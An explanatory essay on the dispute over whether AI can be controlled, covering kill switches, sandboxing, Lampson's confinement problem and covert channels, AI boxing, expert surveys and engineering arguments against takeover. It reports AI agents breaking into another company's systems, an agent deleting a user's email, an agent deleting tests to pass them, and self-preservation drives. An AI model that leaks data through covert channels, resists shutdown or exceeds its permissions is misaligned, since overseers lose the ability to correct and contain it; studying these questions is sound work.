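# Why software practitioners and alignment researchers disagree about whether AI can be controlled

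## What it means to control an AI system, and who disagrees about it

An AI system is controllable to the extent that people can limit, correct or stop it, whatever it is trying to do. Software practitioners and alignment researchers often disagree about how controllable AI is. Practitioners, who build, operate or secure software, tend to expect that the methods used to control other software will also work on AI. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, tend to doubt that those methods will still work once the systems become capable enough. The disagreement reached a wider public in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That month, two members of the US Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". *An ‘AI Kill Switch Act,’ engaged* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the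 bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order them to use those means.

In public, people usually argue about whether we can just switch an AI system off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump's answer that people "always have something to stop them". An operator, a security engineer and an alignment researcher would each understand the question differently.

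To an operator, whether an AI system can be controlled is a question about machines and who runs them. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who considers shutting off a system at a single site technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." But a commercial AI model runs in many places at once. In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, the software engineer Steve Newman considered in late 2023 what someone at OpenAI would have to do to stop GPT-4, then the company's leading model. That person would have to turn off ChatGPT and several separate interfaces through which other firms' programs reached the model, in data centres around the world. Microsoft also ran its own copies, and both companies probably had experimental copies that nobody had listed. Shutdowns don't always last, either.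 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after release, and accidentally put it back online a week later.

*Can't we just unplug it?* (Sourbut, 2023) points out that engineers also regard any single point of failure as a devastating design fault, and plan for the service to continue if someone cuts power to some of the machines. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns customer organizations that a shutdown could disrupt their daily work and that they need a plan for it. So the operator's answer to whether an AI system can be shut down is roughly yes, given a list of every copy, a known owner for each, and some rehearsal.

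A security engineer assessing an AI kill switch wants to know what threat it must stop. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, contrasts two cases. If a malicious person is using a commercial model, the provider can block that person's network address or account. If an agent has left its test environment without its operator knowing, somebody first has to find out where it is running, and several organizations may have to act together, using broader and more disruptive measures. Salesforce's MuleSoft division already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that cuts off the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios, the company says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, a claim that a security engineer would want to test before relying on it.

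Alignment researchers are concerned with how the system itself behaves. A system can't finish most tasks if it is turned off, so one that searches widely for ways to finish will tend to find ways of staying on, unless its training has somehow ruled them out. Sourbut's essay separates this question from the mechanics of shutdown, since a system with no tendency to resist can still be very hard to turn off. Some people on this side also use "off-switch" in a much broader sense. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that it is the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict AI development, should governments ever want to.

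### Three claims in one dispute

To contain a system is to keep it from affecting anything outside a set boundary. A laboratory contains a model, for instance, if it runs the model on one machine and lets nothing out except a test score. Much of the quarrel about control runs together three claims about containment:

- The engineering claim: good engineering can contain the AI systems that exist today.
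- The organizational claim: the organizations that build and use these systems will in fact contain them.
- The capability claim: people can contain a system more capable than its keepers.

Many people accept one of these claims and reject another. Vermeer accepts the engineering claim for a single site, though he thinks a cutoff on a global scale is "almost impossible". He told Hall that he doubts the organizational claim even where the engineering is easy, because the owner would lose money and competitive position by shutting a system down. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the AI break-ins so far "have generally been security incidents" and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future, so he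 left the capability claim open. The same article reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. That fear concerns systems much more advanced than today's, and someone could share it while thinking today's barriers are sound.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier is also pessimistic, but for different reasons. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he calls all attempts at control futile, including kill switches and research pauses, because most rules stop at national borders and anyone can run a freely available model on their own computers. This is an argument against the organizational claim on a global scale, and it doesn't depend on AI being smarter than the people who control it.

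Different evidence bears on each of these claims. A company mistakenly leaving a test environment connected to the internet is evidence of how organizations behave, but much weaker evidence about whether a well-built environment would contain a more capable system. A theorem about all possible programs does not settle whether one company can isolate one model this year. The line between the engineering claim and the capability claim is also blurred, because capability varies by degree and by subject. A model may find software flaws faster than the people guarding it but be worse than them at most other things.

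### The working terms

The most common tool of containment is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which untrusted software runs. A phone runs each app in its own sandbox, so a text editor can change its own documents but cannot open the banking app's files. An air gap is stricter because the computer has no network connection, and data reach it only when someone carries them in, as when a technician brings updates to a plant's control room on a disk. But a coding agent behind an air gap cannot download the software libraries it needs for its task, so its operators will feel some pressure to make an exception.

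A threat model describes who might attack a system, with what abilities and to what end. A hospital may worry about criminals who lock its records and demand a ransom, and about an employee who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis. Backups help against the criminals but not the employee. In most threat models, the attacker is outside the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), a paper from Trail of Bits, criticises the use of threat modelling in AI mainly because the method exists to protect a system from its surroundings, while methods from safety engineering deal with harm that the system itself may do. Containing an AI means protecting the surroundings from the system, because the software inside the boundary is the possible adversary.

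Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior and apparent goals match what people want from it. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent could repair the program or delete the tests. Both satisfy the instruction as worded, but only the repair is aligned with what the user meant. A capable optimizer searches widely and well for ways to achieve a goal, including ways its designers did not foresee. The better it searches, the more often it will find solutions like deleting the tests. Schneier's essay compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and argues that goals stated in human language always leave something out.

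This disagreement wouldn't matter much if language models only produced text. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in a second program, called a harness, which gives it a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a mail program. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats, sometimes for hours, until the task ends. To act on real accounts, the harness also needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it log in. Each account's permissions determine what the harness can do once logged in, such as whether it can only read messages or also send and delete them.

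Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, mentions a director of AI safety at Meta who watched her own agent delete her email. Different training could have made the model less likely to issue the command, and an account without permission to delete would have blocked the command even if the model issued it. Practitioners generally restrict permissions first. Alignment researchers do not dispute that this works on a mailbox, but they worry about an agent that can obtain permissions nobody gave it.

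### What each group does, and what its work teaches

Operators and builders write software, release it and keep it running. They monitor its health and take turns being on call at night in case it fails. Their feedback is quick and plentiful. A bad release causes errors within minutes, someone reverses it, and the team writes down what went wrong. Sourbut, who has both made and received the night-time calls, credits the experience with a "visceral appreciation" of reliability. The failures these teams handle, such as a broken disk, rarely involve an opponent searching for the weakest part of the recovery plan.

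Security specialists do have opponents. They review designs, attack their clients' systems with permission, and investigate break-ins, which teaches them what they call the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. They learn a great deal from a break-in that somebody notices, but less from a quiet year, which may mean either that the defences held or that nobody noticed a break-in. Security work also doesn't lead everyone to the same opinion about AI. Dinaburg's remarks are fairly reassuring, but Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, told Hall for the same article that when thousands of agents coordinate, "at a certain point" they will find a way in.

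Alignment researchers train models, test them in situations where misbehaviour would be rewarded, examine their internal workings, and reason about systems that nobody has built yet. Experiments on present models can produce results within days, but the systems that worry these researchers most cannot be tested because they do not exist. Some in the field expect the first clear failure to come too late to learn from. Security people find this frustrating. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* observes that predictions of when AI might cause extinction are "unfalsifiable in the near term", whereas anyone can check whether a company has a containment plan. That is a fair complaint about the dates, but it does not show whether the danger is real, since a prediction that cannot be checked today may still come true.

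These groups are defined by the work people do, and only surveys can show how their opinions divide. Many people belong to more than one group. AI companies employ security engineers alongside alignment researchers, and Sourbut drew on experience as an engineer to write about both shutdown and its incentives. Ho, a hardware engineer quoted by Dataconomy, has warned that much safety work is done in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He thinks that assumption may fail as models become more devious.

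*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two fields by type of threat, assigning unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. An agent that gets around a barrier to finish its task fits neither field well, because no person is attacking and no component has broken.

### From confinement to boxing

Both sides' ideas can be traced to a three-page paper by Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who gives private data to a program owned by someone else, such as accounts to a tax program. Known methods could already stop the program from reading any other data, but it could still pass the customer's data to its owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas a wrong calculation can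 be detected in the program's results.

Lampson's examples of leaks begin with obvious ones, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. The program might also encode information in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. A bill that can come to any of 1,024 different amounts carries ten bits of information, since 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is supposed to reach the owner. Or the program might vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. He called this effect on the computer's load a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information at all. The signal would be faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that the methods of information theory can get a message through reliably however small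 the effect is, provided it is not zero.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to stop it leaking data, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. His alternative was to trust the operating system's core, list every channel, and then block each one or let the customer determine what goes into it. Where that would take too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how fast data may escape. Lampson thought the scheme might be feasible, but conceded that there was unlikely to be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. A practitioner can read the paper as a plan of work, with any remaining leak to be measured and reduced. The concession matters more to an alignment researcher, because a capable optimizer might find a channel missing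 from the list.

"Boxing" an AI means confining a program that may itself be the adversary. *Guillotine* (2025) begins its history of the idea with a 1966 paper by I. J. Good, which described an "intelligence explosion" that would follow once a machine surpassed human reasoning. Philosophers and AI researchers later asked whether people could keep such a machine in a box that limited what it learned and did. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) defines the task as preventing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better, from tampering with its environment without authorization, while ensuring that people's observations of it during testing remain trustworthy. This is a broader goal than Lampson's. His program needed an owner outside to receive the data, whereas a boxed AI could do harm without an accomplice, through its actions as well as through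 what it reveals. It could also escape through the people who read its output.

The 2016 paper argued that even imperfect containment could lower the risk, and that developers should build it early, while mistakes were still tolerable. Four years later, Roman Yampolskiy, one of its authors, was much more pessimistic about containing the most powerful systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus among researchers that confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain", although it supports this with quotations from other theorists, not a survey or an experiment. One of those theorists, the philosopher David Chalmers, calls a truly leakproof box "impossible, or at least pointless", since nobody can learn anything from the machine inside if no information comes out. The two papers are compatible, because a box can be worth building for the systems it will hold even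 if a stronger one would escape. *Guillotine*, a design for isolating a hostile model from the hardware upwards, came 52 years after Lampson's note and is by its own account the first work to describe in detail how to confine AI at the level of computer systems.

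## What surveys show about the two groups

No one seems to have surveyed operators, security specialists and alignment researchers using the same questions about controlling advanced AI. The closest is a small survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field grouped the respondents by job and asked, among other things, whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Almost all the safety researchers rejected the idea. Contrary to the usual picture of the dispute, the engineers and researchers in industry had little confidence in it either.

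### Field's survey of AI experts

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the work. Participants needed either a year's experience in machine learning or an accepted paper. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent worked in AI safety.

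In Field's survey, "industry" means engineers and researchers who work on AI itself. Field did not seek out people such as hospital server administrators or bank security testers, so the survey covers only the practitioners closest to AI research.

The survey's statements came from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments about AI risk from the interviews, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after a short reading, which hardly changed their ratings. The table gives the average ratings from before the reading, with some statements shortened. In the survey, AGI meant AI systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

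| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
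| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry respondents were the most likely to see future AIs as tools and to call the risks overstated. Confidence in the off switch does not seem to explain these views, since they averaged 2.71 on the statement about it, below the midpoint and slightly below the academics. Only 35 percent of all respondents agreed with that statement.

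Industry respondents' doubts about the technology may explain more. They mostly did not think existing methods could produce AGI, while safety researchers leaned towards thinking they could. People who do not expect a dangerous system to be built can be unworried without believing that it could be switched off. The two groups were close on self-preservation, the idea that a capable system will try to stay on, at 3.71 for safety researchers and 3.36 for industry. That is surprising, because the idea is central to the alignment researchers' case, and the people who build AI leaned towards accepting it.

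The off-switch statement also has a weakness in the word "always". Someone might disagree with it because they doubt the engineering claim, the organizational claim or the capability claim, and the score would not show which. A survey that asked about each claim separately would be more useful than a larger survey that used the same statement.

Field also found that the answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could turn off a misbehaving system. They wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe, and they were more likely to work in safety. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" averaged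 3.4 on the question about turning a system off, compared with 1.8 for those who would never build it.

These are clusters of statements, though, and plenty of people must agree with some from each. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20 percent agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated in public debate and still deserve a researcher's attention.

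### How much weight the numbers can bear

Field does not give the number of people behind each average, but the averages strongly suggest about 7 safety researchers and 14 industry respondents. Every figure for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, 4.71 is 33/7), and every figure for industry is a whole number of fourteenths. The academic figures fit a group of 55. The percentages for each job fit a total of 86 people better than 111, perhaps because some respondents left before they reached that question.

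If there were seven safety researchers, their ratings of the off switch totaled nine. Either five chose 1 and two chose 2, or six chose 1 and one chose 3, so none of them agreed. The order of the other two groups means much less, because the difference between industry respondents and academics would have disappeared if one industry respondent had answered 4 instead of 1. With only 14 industry respondents and such varied answers, chance could easily move their average by a third of a point, which is more than its distance from the midpoint. The survey therefore can't show that people in industry distrust the off switch, though it does count against the idea that they broadly trust it.

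The gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is harder to attribute to chance. It was about 1.4 points on the off switch, and the gap between safety and industry was about 2 points on whether the risks are overstated. But most of the seven safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship, and people who have been through the same programme may agree with each other more than researchers across their field do.

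Some evidence suggests that the field is less united. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts held in 2023 and early 2024, found more opposition to the standard views than its author had expected. Seven interviewees accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Interviewees commonly complained that the field relies too much on theoretical argument. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the sample omits an institute that many interviewees criticized.

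Field's best-known result concerns experts' familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the thesis that very different goals favour the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. The paper's summary wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of the term. That share must be higher than 37 percent, because 37 percent knew at least a little about the idea and the other 63 percent included some who had only heard of it.

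Field suggests from results like this that scepticism about AI risk may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, yet a correlation of that size would be too weak to appear in Field's diagram of connected beliefs, which starts at 0.25.

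Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. It is not known whether reading the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek the arguments out. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job, so their answers would produce some correlation between knowing the term and worrying even if reading changed nobody's mind. People can evidently also encounter an idea without learning its name, since 51 percent of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most barely knew the technical term.

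### Other surveys of AI researchers

The interviews that Field drew on date from February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates spoke to 97 people, 92 of them chosen from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. The interviewees disagreed about whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and whether this would be dangerous. The most common objections were that designers would not give a system an objective that created this incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be monitoring it. Both are engineering answers to the problem. Of the interviewees, 76 percent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

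AI Impacts, a research organization, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent, or 10 percent on one version of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was at least 5 percent in both industry and academia. It was also 5 percent among people who had given the subject little thought. Alignment researchers' answers can't explain the 5 percent median, because only about one respondent in ten claimed a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

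Critics object more to the survey's questions than to its sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, says he declined to take part because many questions started from a "doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. This omission is a serious problem for anyone studying control, since a person who answers 5 percent might expect barriers to fail or might expect an owner not to use them.

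AI Impacts has a reasonable reply to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in its survey. The invitation did not mention risk, the organization paid people to respond, and about 95 percent of those who answered the first question finished the survey. The results therefore make it hard to argue that hardly anyone who works on AI is concerned, although the estimates are not necessarily reliable forecasts, and AI Impacts doesn't present them as such.

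A different question produced a very different result in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked people to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse and 9 percent misinformation. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the 3 percent figure was much the same in universities and in industry.

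This finding does not contradict the AI Impacts result, though the London team treats it as a corrective to talk of extinction. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake news. The two teams have also argued over response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues give theirs as 7.6 percent, counting everyone who began the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, which is about right if only the responses O'Donovan's team finally used are counted. AI Impacts' own rate was 15 percent.

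In the London survey, 5 percent of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. As in Field's table, people who doubted that such systems were coming worried less about them, whatever they thought about barriers and off switches.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggests that "industry" is too broad a category. The study is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sharpest division was between universities and the companies that build the most advanced models. All the interviewees at those companies had engaged with the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself, and reported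 regular discussion of it at work. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Some of the people closest to building AI systems take runaway scenarios more seriously than academics do. They may have better information, but interviewees also suggested less flattering reasons, including that believers tend to join such companies and that the companies have investors to impress. The sample was also far from random, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of their interviewees through contacts from an alignment training programme.

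Newer figures are scarce. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used 1,321 responses from an earlier survey of AI researchers as its human benchmark. All these surveys of researchers predate the break-ins of July 2026, so they can't show whether those events changed anyone's opinion.

### What surveys ask developers and security staff

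Surveys of working programmers are far larger, but they are mostly about whether AI gives correct answers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers in 2025. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell. According to Tech Brew (2025), 46 percent distrusted the tools' accuracy, up from 31 percent a year earlier, and about 31 percent used AI agents at least once a month. A 2025 survey by the makers of Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, found nearly the same level of distrust, at 45 percent, even though 88 percent of respondents used AI tools every month.

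Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that lack of trust in the results was the biggest obstacle to learning with AI, cited by 47 percent of weekly users and 38 percent of daily users. Waters (2026) cautions in *Stack Overflow Survey* that the site recruits mainly through its own channels, so its keenest users are more likely to respond.

These developers' scepticism does not mean they agree with the alignment researchers. A programmer who distrusts a model's code will read and test it before running it, and may feel entirely in control while doing so. Practitioners expect AI to make mistakes, but they also expect to catch them.

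A poll of security and audit staff addressed the dispute much more directly. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-six percent did not know, 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. In ISACA's European results, 59 percent did not know and 21 percent said half an hour or less. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39 percent of respondents to the same poll did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting an AI system down.

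Human supervision was also inconsistent. Only 36 percent of respondents told ISACA that people approve most AI actions before the system carries them out, and 20 percent did not know how people at their organization oversee AI decisions. Commentary published with ISACA's full results calls this "a basic readiness problem", because an organization needs to know in advance who may halt a system and under what conditions.

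Some of these respondents work in audit or privacy and may not know what the on-call engineer knows, so 56 percent probably overestimates the share of organizations that lack an answer. Even so, the result counts against the organizational claim. It is less informative about the capability claim, because respondents who answered "within an hour" were describing software their employers run today. They might answer differently about an AI system that was better at computer security than their employers' staff.

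## The case from building and running computer systems

Many people who build computers doubt that AI could take over the world, because they know how hard it is to get even one new machine to start. Bryan Cantrill sets out this view at length in *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), a talk at a software conference, where he answers the claim that AI might wipe out humanity largely by telling stories about bugs. Cantrill co-founded Oxide Computer, which had by then spent four years designing a new kind of server rack and the software that runs it.

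### Two bugs at Oxide

Either of these bugs could have ended the company, since without a fix it would have had nothing to sell.

In the first, a processor would not start. A server's processor goes through a fixed power-up sequence before it runs any programs. Cantrill's slides describe how Oxide's engineers followed the documented sequence, but the processor kept restarting it after 1.25 seconds of inactivity. They suspected the power supply, but the power looked good, and improving it further changed nothing. Next they used tiny wires to connect pins that the design left unconnected. This should have made no difference, and it didn't help either.

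After several weeks they found the cause in the voltage regulator, a chip that supplies whatever voltage the processor requests. The regulator was setting the right voltage, but a fault in its built-in software kept it from sending the message that confirmed the change. Without that message, the processor restarted. The processor maker's own power-checking tool had missed the fault because it did not check for the message. With corrected software in the regulator, the processor started.

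The second bug affected the link between the processor and a network card. The link has several parallel lanes, and the two ends must tune each lane at every start. On Oxide's machines, some lanes often failed to tune. The engineers could see from the processor's status records where tuning stopped, but not why. Eventually they found that the card worked if they reset it twice. Other companies had not run into the problem because the standard startup software on most computers had been sending a second reset for generations, probably for some device from the 1980s or 1990s. Oxide had written its own startup software without the extra reset. The card's maker confirmed that its cards had behaved this way for 19 years.

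In both bugs and several others, Cantrill says, the documentation misled the engineers, the fault lay where two components met, and the fix was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. He says a superintelligent being would not have suggested such a fix, because everything written down indicated that it was pointless. The team found the fixes through experiment, stubbornness and the habit of looking at one another's problems. In a third case, where data was being corrupted at random, the clue came from someone less expert than the rest, who noticed that the affected memory addresses looked alike.

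### From bugs to takeover

Cantrill then turns to the ways in which people imagine an AI killing everyone. He finds three: it gets hold of nuclear weapons, makes a new biological weapon, or develops molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom. He leaves nuclear weapons aside because serious people have worried about them since the dawn of the atomic age. The other two would have to be engineered, and he considers both harder than building a computer. His argument has three premises:

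1. To take over, an AI would have to engineer new things in the physical world.
2. Such engineering takes slow trial and error and human qualities such as teamwork, as well as intelligence.
3. Software has no hands, so it would depend on people, who could refuse to help or fight back.

If all three are true, people would have years of warning and many chances to say no. Cantrill concludes that the risk of extinction is negligible, and that the serious risks are existing problems that AI will make worse, such as racism and economic dislocation. He wants governments to enforce and extend existing rules on bioweapons research and self-driving cars. He thinks a pause on AI research would be "brazenly authoritarian".

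The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had made some of the same points seven years earlier. His *Superintelligence* (2016) replies to a book of the same name, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine might improve itself rapidly until nobody could control it. Cegłowski thought that having to grow up would slow such a machine down. Even the cleverest child needs years of contact with the world, and the first advanced AI could learn only from people, at the speed they talk. He also objected to treating intelligence as a property of single minds. He said that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip, because the ability to make one is spread across a whole civilization.

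Cegłowski's best-known example is that the physicist Stephen Hawking could understand a cat perfectly and still fail to talk it into a carrier. He suggests that groups fare little better, since the Australian army used machine guns against emus in the 1930s and lost. These jokes support Cantrill's third premise, that being clever does not give anyone power over creatures that will not cooperate. The cat is a poor comparison, though, because Hawking shared no language with it, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The emus survived the cull but gained no power over how people governed Australia.

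Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the academic version of the case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which are "normal" in their sense even though they transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

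This is Cantrill's slow feedback on the scale of a society. It also changes what control means, because people exercise it at many points, such as when a regulator approves a drug or a firm decides what an agent may do. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

There is some tension between their wish to ease the bottlenecks, for example by making drug testing faster, and the possibility that whatever slows AI's benefits is also slowing its dangers. Each reform has to speed up the benefits without speeding up the dangers. Institutions also mainly delay people who ask permission. A hospital's purchasing committee can hold up a new AI product for a year, but it can't delay an agent that breaks into the hospital's network.

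### Whether a takeover needs new engineering

An AI would not have to build anything if existing machines, money and people were enough for its purposes. Cegłowski lists the six skills that Bostrom thought an AI would need to take over the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Manipulation and hacking need no new machines, and an AI could make money using machines that other people own. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without their developer's direction. They did no physical engineering to break in.

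So the first premise fails for many ways of losing control, but it is more plausible for extinction. Killing everyone would take a weapon that works. An AI that outlasted humanity would also need power stations, chip factories and someone to replace broken parts. Cantrill jokes that an AI would want one of Oxide's racks and would find it very hard to build. Cegłowski's stranded chip designers would have the same difficulty. As long as AI depends on a human economy for its hardware, it has a reason to keep that economy going. This gives people some protection against extinction, but little against an AI that gains power over them while they keep running the power stations.

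Cantrill has kept pressing the point about weapons. In late July 2026, days after news of the break-in, he and the programmer Simon Willison discussed the "accidental cybersecurity attacks" on Cantrill's podcast, Oxide and Friends. Willison (2026) also quotes Cantrill's doubts about how an AI could supply anyone with a bioweapon, and his plea to "have a biologist weigh in". That is a fair demand, but Cantrill's own case rests on a comparison with a field outside his own. He says in his slides that he can't speak to building bioweapons, yet he calls a new computer "surely simpler". A weapon that only has to do damage might not need the same standard of engineering as a computer that has to work reliably for paying customers.

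### Whether AI can do slow, experimental work

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, devoted a 65-minute episode to Cantrill's talk. Shapira (2025), in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, summarizes the talk's thesis as saying that physical engineering is too complex for any AI to do better than teams of human engineers, and responds, "I completely disagree." The disagreement depends heavily on what "intelligence" includes. Cantrill uses the word for something like exam ability, and says that nobody would hire engineers on a test score alone. People who fear superintelligence usually mean the ability to achieve goals, which would include running experiments, persisting with them and dividing the work.

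Cantrill's bugs show that nobody could have got the machine working by thought alone, but they are weaker evidence that it took human character. The engineers needed a record of the messages between two chips to find the first bug, and a program that checked for the missing confirmation would have caught it. Other computers' startup software already included the second reset, so an AI that had read enough of that software might have suggested it quite early. Both bugs also had a clear test of success, which was whether the processor started.

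AI agents have improved fastest at work with a clear test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent has a one-half chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. The agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the expert's time, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example from the original set of tasks, speeding up a program by using a graphics chip, which would take a specialist about eight hours.

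The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a skilled person, and an agent may take more or less time. Counting Oxide's hunt for the missing message as roughly three weeks of one engineer's work gives 120 hours. If the trend continued and such bugs were like METR's tasks, agents' horizons would reach that length in about eight months.

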